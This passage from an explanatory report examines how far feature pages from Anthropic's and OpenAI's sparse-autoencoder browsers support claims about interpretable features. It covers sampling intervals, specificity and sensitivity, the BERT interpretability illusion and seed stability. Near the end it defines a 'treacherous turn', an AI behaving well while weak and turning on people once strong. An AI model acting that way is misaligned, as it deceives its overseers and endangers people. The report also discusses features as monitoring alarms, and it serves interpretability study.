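Here *p̂* is the share in the sample, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for an interval that captures the true value about 95% of the time. The interval is 71% to 87%. In a dictionary with 12 million live features, even the lower end would mean about 8.5 million interpretable features. These would represent fewer than 8.5 million separate concepts, because large dictionaries split subjects like San Francisco across several features.

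The formula does not include the size of the dictionary, so a sample of 100 features is as informative about a dictionary of 12 million as about one of 1 million, as long as every feature had the same chance of being chosen.

A random sample can also give a likely upper limit on the failure rate. If a reader checks 300 random features and none fails, the failure rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 passes in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). If the company picked the 300 features, the same result might only mean that it picked features that pass.

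These intervals account only for chance in which features were sampled. If the reader judges too leniently or the test is poor, a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

### Anthropic's 100 features and 100 neurons

Anthropic did draw random samples. Early in their paper, Templeton and colleagues defer stronger claims, "such as most features being interpretable", to a later section, where they compare the autoencoder's features with the model's own neurons.

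Anthropic's researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret, since a typical neuron was active in several unrelated contexts. They then automated the comparison with 100 of each. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron and used it to predict activations it had not seen. Better explanations should give better predictions, and the features scored significantly higher on average. In another test, Claude 3 Opus graded how well descriptions matched the activating text. Random features again did better than neurons, which this time came from the layer just before the one the autoencoder reads.

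The paper presents the scores as charts. The text doesn't give the averages, the ID numbers of the 100 features, or the dictionary they came from. If the researchers had drawn them from the full 34-million-feature dictionary, about 65 of the 100 would have been dead, with no activations to explain. They must have excluded dead features or used a smaller dictionary.

The design is a sound way to test whether features are easier to interpret than neurons. It does not settle whether most features are interpretable, because neurons are hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of the 100 features and 30 of the 100 neurons meet some standard. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 17 to 43, so the features are clearly easier to interpret. If 35 features and 5 neurons meet the standard, the difference is also 30 points, but about two thirds of the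 features fail. To support a claim about most features, Anthropic would have needed to set a passing score and report how many features reached it.

Readers cannot repeat the comparison using the browser, because they don't know which features were sampled and the browser has no pages for Claude 3 Sonnet's neurons. They could grade other features by eye, but unless they can open pages by number, they would be limited to features that Anthropic chose to discuss or put on its map. A list of the 100 feature numbers, with a working page for each, would have let readers check the feature half of the comparison. That would have been a small addition for a company that could produce feature pages in bulk.

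OpenAI's closest equivalent is for GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues calculated explanation scores for 400 random features from each of a range of autoencoders, but found it hard to read any trends from the results. They also say that most GPT-2 small features seemed interpretable even on random activations, but they give no count. OpenAI released these autoencoders, so anyone can draw a new sample and count the interpretable features. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues report no explanation scores. They say that many random activations do not yet fit a single meaning, but don't give a percentage.

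### The random button and feature 5140

The random button in OpenAI's GPT-4 viewer draws only from the 65,536 features that have a page, out of 16 million in the dictionary. A reader who used it 100 times and found 80 interpretable features could estimate that 71% to 87% of the features with pages are interpretable, provided each page was equally likely to come up. What this implies about the whole dictionary depends on how OpenAI chose those features. If the choice was effectively random, the same range applies to the whole dictionary. If nothing is known about the choice, the earlier bound applies, with *f* at about 0.4%, and the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.9%.

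If OpenAI took the features with the lowest index numbers, the subset would probably be as good as a random one. Gao and colleagues start every feature in a random direction, and their training method treats all features alike, so a feature's index number should be unrelated to what it learns to respond to. This would not hold if OpenAI sorted the features after training, for example by how often they activate.

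An outsider could look for signs of sorting or filtering. If the pages are an unfiltered block, about 7% of them, or some 4,600, should belong to dead features and have little or no text. A reader who pressed the button 100 times would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing no dead features. If none appeared, OpenAI probably removed them, or the button skips them. Removing dead features would not bias a sample of live ones, but it would show that the subset had been filtered.

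The low number of feature 5140 is a weaker clue. It fits the explanation that OpenAI picked the first block of features, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI had picked them some other way and renumbered them. Recording more feature numbers would not show which explanation is right.

Feature 5140 is a useful case because nobody at OpenAI seems to have put it forward. Willison, an outsider, opened its page, saw three apparently unrelated themes and said so publicly.

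Willison calls feature 5140 the most interesting he had found so far, so he had looked at others and chosen this one rather than sampling at random. He doesn't say how many he saw or how many had a clear theme. His choice may have worked against OpenAI, since an odd mixture is more interesting to write about than a feature for commas. Even if he had picked 5140 at random and looked at no others, one failure would be compatible with a pass rate as high as about 97%.

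To use the button as a test, a reader would need to decide in advance what counts as interpretable, press it a fixed number of times, and record every feature number and verdict, including those for uninteresting features. A second reader could then grade the same pages without seeing the first reader's verdicts. Neither would need OpenAI's permission while the viewer is online.

### Figures for whole dictionaries

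Both companies published figures that describe an entire dictionary or the model's behavior when run with it. Readers cannot confirm any of these figures from feature pages, no matter how many they open.

| Published figure | Value | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features, Claude 3 Sonnet | About 2%, 35% and 65% in the 1-, 4- and 34-million dictionaries | Every feature's activations on 10 million tokens |
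| Dead features, GPT-4 | 7% | The same |
| Variance explained, Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% | The model's vectors and the rebuilt ones |
| Features with no closely matching neuron, Claude 3 Sonnet | 82% of a random subset of the 1-million dictionary | Activations of all neurons in the earlier layers |
| London boroughs with a feature, Claude 3 Sonnet | About 60% in the 34-million dictionary | New prompts and a search of the whole dictionary |
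| GPT-4's performance on rebuilt vectors | Equal to a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute | Running GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted |

The companies' shares of dead features differ partly because of training. Gao and colleagues report that up to 90% of features were dead in their tests when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this share by initializing each feature's encoder weights in line with its decoder direction and by adding a training term that makes dead features reconstruct what the live ones miss. Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the size of the sample. A feature that activates on average once in 20 million tokens has about a 60% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million, if its activations are scattered at random. Some of the features Anthropic counted as dead may therefore respond to very rare things.

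Readers might most expect to check the borough figure, since it is about recognisable subjects. Templeton and colleagues first confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs. For such questions, they generally run a prompt that names the item, take the five features most active on its last token, have Sonnet explain each one, and ask a person whether any explanation singles out the item. Under this strict standard, an explanation fails if it refers to mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman, but just passes if the wording is "especially" Feynman.

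A feature page could confirm that a particular borough has a feature, but not that a borough lacks one, because that is a claim about every feature in the dictionary. Even Anthropic's method leaves some doubt, since it would count a borough feature that ranked sixth as missing. A missing feature also does not mean that the autoencoder has lost the information. "Scaling Monosemanticity" points out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

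Using the same method on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept appears about once per *N* tokens of training text, where *N* is the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, they would expect to need about a billion live features. They estimated frequency by searching for the bare name, which overcounts elements like lead, whose name has other meanings. The trend suggests that a dictionary is especially likely to leave out rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, and OpenAI writes that fully mapping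 a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features. So even a browser with a page for every live feature would be an incomplete list of what the model represents.

The GPT-4 autoencoder's score depends heavily on the measure used. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions while the model ran, then measured how well it predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. By an older measure, the same autoencoder scores 98.2%. That measure compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the vectors to zero, which is so severe that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only the 98.2% would think the features captured nearly everything GPT-4 does.

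### Whether a second dictionary would have the same features

A feature page is evidence about one dictionary from one training run. The claim that Claude 3 Sonnet itself has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is safer if another run would find the same feature.

Paulo and Belrose tested this on open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same effect in several layers of three models, with two datasets and several types of autoencoder. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.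 *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* (2026) takes up the same problem.

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the design Anthropic used, were more stable across seeds than those with TopK, the design OpenAI used, even at the same level of sparsity. This suggests that the GPT-4 dictionary would change more in a second training run than the Claude 3 Sonnet ones, but that is a guess, because both companies' dictionaries are far larger than those in the study and come from different models.

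Two dictionaries could share 30% of their features and each be 80% interpretable, so low agreement between dictionaries would not necessarily undermine a claim about how common interpretable features are. It would matter more for claims about particular features. If a feature for deception appears in one run and not in the next, its absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that the model has no such concept, and a safety check that relies on that feature may not carry over to a new dictionary.

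Comparing Anthropic's three dictionaries cannot show how stable the features are, because the dictionaries differ in size as well as in their training runs. The LessWrong post found no counterpart in another dictionary for 15 of the 22 features it compared, but the cause could be the difference in size, the random seed or the incomplete list of published features. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to train two dictionaries of the same size on Claude 3 Sonnet from different seeds and publish the share of features that match.

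## What top activating examples show and what weaker activations add

Even if features were chosen at random, a reader would judge each one from a selection of its activations, and researchers usually start with the strongest. Templeton and colleagues mostly show top activating examples, which they treat as the most extreme cases of whatever the feature represents. This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activity. If this is right, activity further along the direction contains more of the concept, so the strongest examples should also be the clearest.

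Top examples are also practical. A person can read 20 passages in a few minutes, and finding the top 20 only requires sorting by activation. A random draw often returns mostly weak activations, which are harder to interpret.

Templeton and colleagues also argue that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behavior, and they expect very weak ones to be "not especially meaningful". They are therefore not too worried when a label fits the weak ones badly.

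### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues objected to relying on the strongest examples before either browser existed, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took one vector of 768 numbers from the final layer and treated each number as the value of one neuron. They then looked at the sentences with the highest values for each neuron in each of four datasets. Their main example is neuron 221.

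| Dataset | Sentences | What most activates neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Sentences that open with a date, such as one about Battle of Britain Day |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |
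| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | No examples given |

Within each dataset, the sentences share a clear theme, but the themes have no obvious connection to one another. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would label this neuron "meanings of songs" and would see nothing in them to suggest a mistake.

To find out how general this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top activating sentences for a neuron, the top activating sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not whether its sentences were top activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 for random directions and 4 of 29 for random sentences. So the top activating sentences usually had something in common, but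 this was true about as often for random directions as for neurons.

The patterns also changed with the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. That average may come from only a handful of neurons. They report 25 neurons, but their counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, so these are probably neuron-dataset pairs.

Differences between the four datasets are part of the explanation. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector with high accuracy. The datasets therefore occupy different regions of BERT's space, and different kinds of sentences lie farthest along any direction in each. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten are likely to share a subject whether or not the direction represents it. Differences between annotators also contributed, as one found an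 average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

The researchers also tested the whole range of activations. They divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. Within one dataset, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from fifth to fifth for 23% to 30% of token-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed a steady trend in the same direction in all four datasets. This suggests that BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning, but most trends found in one dataset would mislead someone who applied them to another.

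### Whether the browsers invite the same mistake

The features in the browsers are less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every dataset has a top ten, even if it contains nothing the neuron is specialized for. A sparse feature is zero on almost all text, so in a collection that never mentioned San Francisco, the Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably have only a few weak activations. A reader would notice this from the activation values, but might not from the shading alone, because it shows strength relative to the strongest activation.

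Most random directions in BERT seemed meaningful, but Anthropic's researchers could not interpret any of the handful of random directions they built for Claude 3 Sonnet without the autoencoder.

The Pile and Common Crawl also cover many kinds of writing, while each BERT dataset covered one. But the top 20 examples can still all come from a narrow part of the collection.

Anthropic's "brain sciences" feature, 34M/9493533, may be such a case. In its printed excerpts, which read like online forum comments, one writer enjoys books on neuroscience, another asks whether to study the subject, and a third calls a book on consciousness "a great place to start". A label such as "people recommending things to read about the brain" would fit them about as well. The Pile also contains many biomedical papers, so the collection may have included plenty of neuroscience that activated the feature less strongly.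 Templeton and colleagues list "neuroscience books and courses" among the things that activate it, along with psychology and philosophy.

Feature 1M/980087 has a similar ambiguity. The paper introduces it as a Los Angeles feature, but several of its excerpts are telephone numbers with Los Angeles area codes or web addresses at the city's university. A few paragraphs later, the paper mentions a "Los Angeles area code feature", which is apparently the same one.

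Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Neither company describes a way to choose the dataset behind a feature page or filter passages by source, so readers can only approximate this test. They can note what kind of text each passage seems to be and check whether the label holds outside the most common kind. Comparing the two browsers does not help, because they differ in more than their text.

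For four features, including the brain sciences one, Anthropic calculated specificity scores using activations from a second collection of text, the autoencoder's training data. A label that scores well there and also fits the feature page has passed a weak version of the recommended test. The test is weak because the training data may contain much the same kinds of writing as the feature page's examples.

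### Anthropic's specificity test

Anthropic used Claude 3 Opus to score four features, which it had labeled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each feature, Claude was given the label and roughly 1,000 activations, and asked to rate each activation on a four-point scale.

| Score | How the label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
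| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Templeton and colleagues chart how often each score occurred at each level of activation. They report that all the inputs with the strongest activations were highly consistent with the label. Scores worsened as activations weakened, which Anthropic had also found in its earlier work on a one-layer model. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, almost all the inputs with the strongest activations refer to the bridge, while those with weaker activations include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

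The scale is more informative than a yes or no because it separates near misses from unrelated passages. A passage about Alcatraz might get a 1 or a 2 for "Golden Gate Bridge", and a passage about tax law should get a 0. The specificity figure also depends on which scores count as correct, so counting only 3s gives a lower figure than counting both 2s and 3s.

The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand and found that Opus generally handled them correctly. They don't mention giving Opus random passages where the feature was inactive. This control would have shown how often Opus rates unrelated text as related to the feature, as the random sentences did in the BERT study. They also chose the four features because they were straightforward to interpret, partly to make the automatic scoring more reliable, so ratings for other features may fall more steeply at weaker activations.

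It is unclear how the 1,000 activations were sampled. If every activation was equally likely to be chosen and only one in 1,000 was near the maximum, the sample would contain about one such activation, which is very little evidence for the finding about strong activations. If strong activations were deliberately oversampled, that finding would be better supported, but the overall distribution of scores would not show how typical activations score.

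### Why weak activations fit less well

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall in scores and don't choose between them. These explanations have different implications for the label, and a reader with a bucketed sample can investigate some of them.

Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. If a story mentions "the bridge" without making clear which one, the Golden Gate Bridge feature might activate a little. Weak activations would then occur mostly on ambiguous passages, some of which would be about the Golden Gate Bridge. Strength may instead represent closeness to a central example, with the bridge itself activating the feature most strongly and Alcatraz activating it less. Weak activations would then occur on passages that are clearly about something related to the bridge, but not the bridge itself.

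The label may also be slightly wrong, which is easier to see at low activations. A reader can test this by writing a new label from the weaker passages and checking whether it also fits the strong ones. For the transit infrastructure feature, strong activations include trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, while weak ones include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. "Ways of getting through or across something" would cover all of these, although the paper uses the narrower label.

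The remaining explanations involve the method or the model's own activity. The autoencoder may be unable to separate features cleanly, and features whose directions are not quite at right angles can interfere with one another. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the encoder for the bridge feature had an offset of −1.1. If a passage about tax law strongly activates another direction that overlaps with the bridge feature's encoder weights enough to add 1.5, the bridge feature activates weakly, at 0.4, even though the passage doesn't mention a bridge.

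Interference should produce passages that activate the feature weakly and seem unrelated to the label and to each other. But a reader could easily miss a subtle common theme or see one that isn't there. Confirming interference would require knowing which other features were active at the same token and how much their directions overlapped, which the feature pages don't show.

Better evidence of interference comes from GPT-2 small, where Gao and colleagues examined the features that were active most often. One of these has a value between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token of a text, but most of its activations are much smaller and occur later. These smaller activations appear uninterpretable, and the researchers conjecture that they are interference with the first-token direction.

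Another GPT-2 small feature is active on about 20% of tokens. Its top activating examples are mostly repetitive sequences, such as series of dates, chapter numbers and chess notation, but its random activations typically appear unrelated and uninterpretable. A reader who saw only the top examples would think "repetition" was an excellent label, though it doesn't explain most of the feature's activations. These are extreme cases, since most GPT-2 small features seemed interpretable even on random activations.

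### Random activations in GPT-4

OpenAI's results for GPT-4 are less encouraging. Gao and colleagues list as a limitation that a large fraction of their features' random activations, "especially in GPT-4, are not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that these activations do not fit a single concept. The researchers think better techniques, more features and more training data might solve the problem. OpenAI's announcement adds that many features activate "with no clear pattern" or have spurious activations unrelated to the concept they usually seem to encode.

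This admission matters because it concerns random activations rather than the strongest ones. A viewer could still be full of convincing pages if those pages show top examples. The admission is also consistent with feature 5140, where Willison saw three unrelated themes. But since OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the passages, outsiders can't tell whether that page shows a confused feature or a clear one with some weak activations mixed in.

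"A large fraction" could mean 30% or 80%. The statement also leaves open whether every feature is clear when strongly active and unclear when weakly active, or whether some features are clear at every strength while others are always unclear. In the first case, readers could trust the labels for strong activations, but in the second, many labels would be worthless. OpenAI could have distinguished the two cases by publishing scores at several activation levels, as Anthropic did for its four features.

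OpenAI's results would probably have been worse without the TopK rule, which removes the smallest activations. Gao and colleagues support this with evidence from Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that describes a feature as a set of short token patterns.

The method starts with up to 16 random activations of a feature. For each one, it finds the shortest stretch of text, ending at the active token, that still gives at least half the original activation. It then replaces each token in the stretch with padding in turn. If the feature stays active, that position becomes a wildcard. The method uses another 16 random activations to test whether the resulting patterns predict when the feature is active.

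The specificity of TopK features, measured as the share of test activations their patterns matched, was more than 1.5 times that of features from an autoencoder with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Their sensitivity was slightly lower, at a little over 0.9 times that of the ReLU features.

This supports the claim that TopK removes spurious activations, but only for features that simple token patterns can describe. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only very simple patterns. It would do badly on features for flawed people or algebraic rings, the kind they say they tended to find in GPT-4. The reported pattern results also appear to come from GPT-2 small.

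TopK can keep some weak activations because it compares a feature with the other features at the same token, not with the feature's own maximum. At a token where little else is active, a feature at 3% of its maximum could still be among the top *k*.

### One feature, several specificity figures

How well a label fits a feature depends a good deal on how the reader combines strong and weak activations. As an invented example, suppose a feature has 20,000 activations in some collection, spread over five bands of equal width.

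| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Number of activations | Share of all activations | Specificity | Number that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 20 | 0.1% | 100% | 20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 180 | 0.9% | 95% | 171 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 800 | 4% | 80% | 640 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3,000 | 15% | 50% | 1,500 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 16,000 | 80% | 20% | 3,200 |

The top 20 examples make up the entire top band, so a reader who sees only those will find that the label always fits. In a bucketed sample with the same number of passages from each band, the label fits 69% of the time, the plain average of the five percentages. Across all 20,000 activations, it fits only 5,531, or 28%.

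A more general formula weights each band by its size and, if desired, by its strength:

$$\text{specificity}_p = \frac{\sum_b n_b\, m_b^{\,p}\, s_b}{\sum_b n_b\, m_b^{\,p}}$$

Here *n* is the number of activations in band *b*, *m* is the band's midpoint (from 0.9 for the top band down to 0.1 for the bottom) and *s* is its specificity. With *p* = 0, all activations count equally and the result is 28%. With *p* = 1, each activation counts in proportion to its strength and the result is about 40%. With *p* = 2, each counts in proportion to the square of its strength and the result is about 58%. The last version has some basis in OpenAI's paper, where Gao and colleagues approximate a feature's importance for reconstruction by its average squared activation.

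| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 only | 100% | Do the feature's strongest responses fall on the concept? |
| Plain average of the bands | 69% | How well does the label fit at a strength level chosen at random? |
| Weighted by count | 28% | When the feature is active at all, how often is the concept present? |
| Weighted by count and strength | 40% | How much of the feature's total activation falls on the concept? |
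| Weighted by count and squared strength | 58% | How much of its contribution to reconstruction falls on the concept? |

The 28% figure is specificity as defined earlier, and it is the one that matters to someone who plans to treat any activation as a sign of the concept. The 40% figure is more relevant to what the feature adds to the model's overall activity. The 69% figure is the easiest to get from a bucketed page but the least useful, because hardly anyone needs to know about a strength level chosen at random.

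A reader needs the share of activations in each band to get from 69% to any of the weighted figures. Anthropic's feature pages apparently did not give these shares in 2024, and it is unknown whether OpenAI's pages do. Without them, the five specificities show only that the figure weighted by count is between 20% and 100%. For Anthropic's four scored features, a reader could roughly estimate the shares, because the paper also charts the distribution of their activations.

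Even knowing each band's share of the activations, a reader would need many passages from the weakest band. If a page shows ten of them and two fit the label, the Wilson interval for that band runs from about 6% to 51%. Because the band holds 80% of the activations, the share of the whole feature's activations that fit the label could be anywhere from 16% to 52%, even if the other four bands were known exactly. With 200 passages and 40 that fit, the range would narrow to about 24% to 33%. Drawing half of a page's passages from the top two bands, which contain 1% of the activations, helps readers find a label but is a poor way to estimate specificity.

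Bands with equal numbers of activations, like the fifths in the BERT study, would have a different weakness. In this example, four of the five would lie entirely within the weakest equal-width band, and the top one would mix the 20 strongest activations with 4,000 others. Equal-width bands are better for seeing how the meaning changes with strength, as long as the page also shows how many activations each band contains.

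### How much the weak activations matter

Anthropic's claim that the largest activations have the most impact is plausible for a single feature at a single token. The decoder adds the feature's direction multiplied by its activation, so an activation in the example's top band adds nine times as much as one in the bottom band. But the bottom band has 800 times as many activations, so it accounts for 53% of the feature's total activation, compared with 0.6% for the top band. Whether that total matters depends on how later layers respond to many small additions, which readers can't learn from example texts.

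Across different features, activation strength is a poor predictor of effect on the model's output. For two prompts, Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero and measured how much the output changed. The correlation between a feature's activation and this change was 0.12. In the prompt about Kobe Bryant, three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A weakly active feature can therefore matter more than a different, strongly active one, which is compatible with the claim about strong and weak activations of the same feature.

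Anthropic's researchers also argue for ignoring the weakest activations because, they report, setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. If weak activations carried much information, removing them should do more damage. However, reconstruction error is squared, so small values have little effect on it. In the example, removing the whole bottom band would remove 53% of the total activation but only 22% of the total squared activation. Anthropic's threshold was probably much lower than a fifth of the maximum, which would make the squared share even smaller relative to the activation share.

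Removing that band would also raise the specificity, weighted by count, from 28% to 58%, but it would discard 3,200 of the 5,531 activations that fit the label. If a safety team used the feature as an alarm with a stricter cut-off, reacting only to activations above 0.6, 191 of its 200 alarms would be correct, but the team would ignore 5,340 other tokens at which the concept was present and the feature was active.

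## Whether a feature's description fits text the browser does not show

Readers cannot estimate a feature's sensitivity from its page, however many passages the page shows, because it leaves out the passages on which the feature did not activate.

Two frequencies would at least give a ceiling. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, always correctly, and its concept is present on one token in ten thousand. In a billion tokens, the feature is active 1,000 times and the concept is present 100,000 times, so the feature catches 1% of cases. If some of its activations were wrong, it would catch fewer. In general:

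$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{specificity} \times \frac{\text{share of tokens where the feature is active}}{\text{share of tokens where the concept is present}}$$

Specificity cannot exceed 1, so sensitivity cannot exceed the share of text on which the feature fires divided by the share that contains the concept. If the concept has a distinctive name, an outsider could estimate the second share by searching The Pile or Common Crawl. It is unknown whether either browser gives the first share, which is also needed to calculate this limit.

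Anthropic's published averages allow a rough check. Fewer than 300 features are active per token, and the largest dictionary has about 12 million live features, so the average live feature is active on fewer than one token in 40,000. Feature 34M/12576250 is labeled "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic". If a tenth of all tokens belong to such text, a feature of average frequency could be active on at most 0.025% of those tokens. This feature may be much more frequent than average, but it would have to be thousands of times more frequent to be active on most of the text its label describes.

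Counting tokens can also make a feature look worse than it is. If the bridge feature is active only on the last token of "the Golden Gate Bridge", it misses the other tokens of the name even though it detects every mention. Counting mentions or passages is fairer for most labels. Low sensitivity can also occur because a topic is split among several features, which is not a defect in any of them. The eleven San Francisco features in Anthropic's largest dictionary may together cover the city well, though each would have low sensitivity if it were labelled "San Francisco".

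### Matching the vocabularies

Researchers may call either rate "precision" or "recall", depending on what they are testing. OpenAI's paper tests how well an explanation predicts a feature's activity, so its recall is what Anthropic calls specificity, and its precision is what Anthropic calls sensitivity.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains autoencoders on artificial data built from 16,384 known features and treats each learned feature as a detector for the known feature it matches best. The table uses three of the four groups from the start of the report: *a*, where the feature is active and the concept is present; *b*, where the feature is active and the concept is absent; and *c*, where the feature is silent and the concept is present.

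| Rate | Anthropic | OpenAI (explanation predicts feature) | SynthSAEBench (feature predicts concept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*/(*a*+*b*) | Specificity | Recall | Precision |
| *a*/(*a*+*c*) | Sensitivity | Precision | Recall |

With artificial data, researchers can calculate both rates exactly because they know where every concept is present. For Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, someone has to judge from the text whether a concept is present.

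### OpenAI's test with token patterns

An explanation's recall and precision can differ widely, as the "don't stop" feature shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection contains the word "stop" 1,000 times, and that the feature activates only on the 50 that follow "don't" or "can't". The explanation "stop" predicts all 50 activations, so its recall is 100%. It also predicts 950 activations that never happen, so its precision is 5%. A feature page would show only the 50 correct predictions, not the 950 wrong ones.

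Gao and colleagues say that measuring precision takes an extremely large amount of compute when GPT-4 has to predict the activations from an English explanation. They therefore used Neuron to Graph, which needs less compute. It builds token patterns from up to 16 random activations and adds a padding token at the start to see whether the feature depends on position in the text. It then measures recall on another 16 activations. Measuring precision requires text that the patterns match, whether or not the feature is active there.

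The paper prints two sample features from this test. For one, the patterns have a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so in Anthropic's terms a label made of these patterns would have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 56%. The feature is active almost everywhere the patterns match, but also in many other places. It may respond partly to jokes and partly to spelling, since its test passages include pranks, "Wine Puns" and a game ability called Prankster, but also "Prickling" and the name "NoPwn1ntended". The recall figure is also imprecise. If it stands for 9 of 16 activations, the Wilson interval is about 33% to 77%.

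For the other feature, precision is 0.06 and recall is 0.05, so short token patterns describe it poorly. Its passages are full of dates, clock times and strings of digits, such as "04Jul65 to 01Aug65". A person might label it "numbers in dates and codes", but the test does not show whether that label would be right.

Gao and colleagues also used the patterns to measure how much of GPT-2 small the explanations cover. They replaced the features' real activations with ones predicted from the patterns, rebuilt the model's vectors and measured how well the model still predicted text. It did better than an explanation using only pairs of adjacent words would allow. The test counts both missed activations, which leave something out of the vector, and false predictions, which add something that doesn't belong.

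The paper reports no precision or recall for explanations of GPT-4 features. According to a footnote, all the paper's results were either qualitatively similar for GPT-2 small and GPT-4 or obtained on only one of them.

The closest test for GPT-4 uses 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the single feature whose value best separated the two classes. On several GPT-4 autoencoders, the scores improved during training and beat those of single numbers from the residual stream. The tasks include text without the concept, but the test picks the best feature for each task and uses its value before the TopK rule sets most values to zero. A good score therefore doesn't show that the feature would be active when the concept is present, or that a reader's label for a page in the viewer would be accurate.

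### Anthropic's checks on new text

Templeton and colleagues give two reasons why sensitivity is hard to measure. It is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. Many features may also represent something narrower than researchers can tell from the examples, so text chosen to fit the label would often not activate them. They expect this to get worse as concepts become more abstract.

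"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports what it calls a basic check. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, removed any English in brackets, and ran the sentences through Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper prints examples in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each of these, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features.

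This is good evidence that the feature does not depend on English words or the Latin alphabet. It is a weak measure of sensitivity, because the opening of an encyclopedia article names and defines its subject, which makes these among the easiest cases. A feature that caught only 61% of such sentences would still pass six independent tests about 5% of the time. The check doesn't cover passing mentions, nicknames, or stories in which characters drive across "the bridge" out of San Francisco.

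Anthropic's researchers tested features for computer code more thoroughly, by varying one thing at a time. Feature 1M/1013764 was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. Nor was it limited to typos in code, because it was active on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. The researchers concluded that it responds to a broad variety of errors in code.

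*Scaling Monosemanticity* tests a feature for addition, 1M/697189, in the same way. The feature is active on a function's name when the function adds two numbers, but not when a function with the same name multiplies them. It is also active when the function adds by calling another function.

These tests are valuable because they include text on which the feature does not activate. A page of buggy programs would fit "typos in code", "errors in code" and perhaps "Python" about equally well, and the researchers could choose between the labels only by trying text on which one of them would fail. But the tests cover only a handful of examples. Templeton and colleagues add that they have not shown the feature responds to all forms of code error, and they suspect that many features together represent such errors.

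Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* included a follow-up on sensitivity by Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson. They had Claude rate existing passages, rather than generate new ones, for relevance to a concept, then checked whether the feature was active on the relevant passages. Individual features were often inactive even where the concept was highly relevant. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

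### Two labels for one feature

Readers who can't supply new text can still compare a label with the printed examples. Feature 34M/29589962 is a good one to try because it has two labels. Its label in the main text of Anthropic's paper is "Treacherous turns", an AI safety term for a scenario in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. Its label in the appendix, where Claude wrote most of the descriptions, is "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event".

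The five printed excerpts are about other things:

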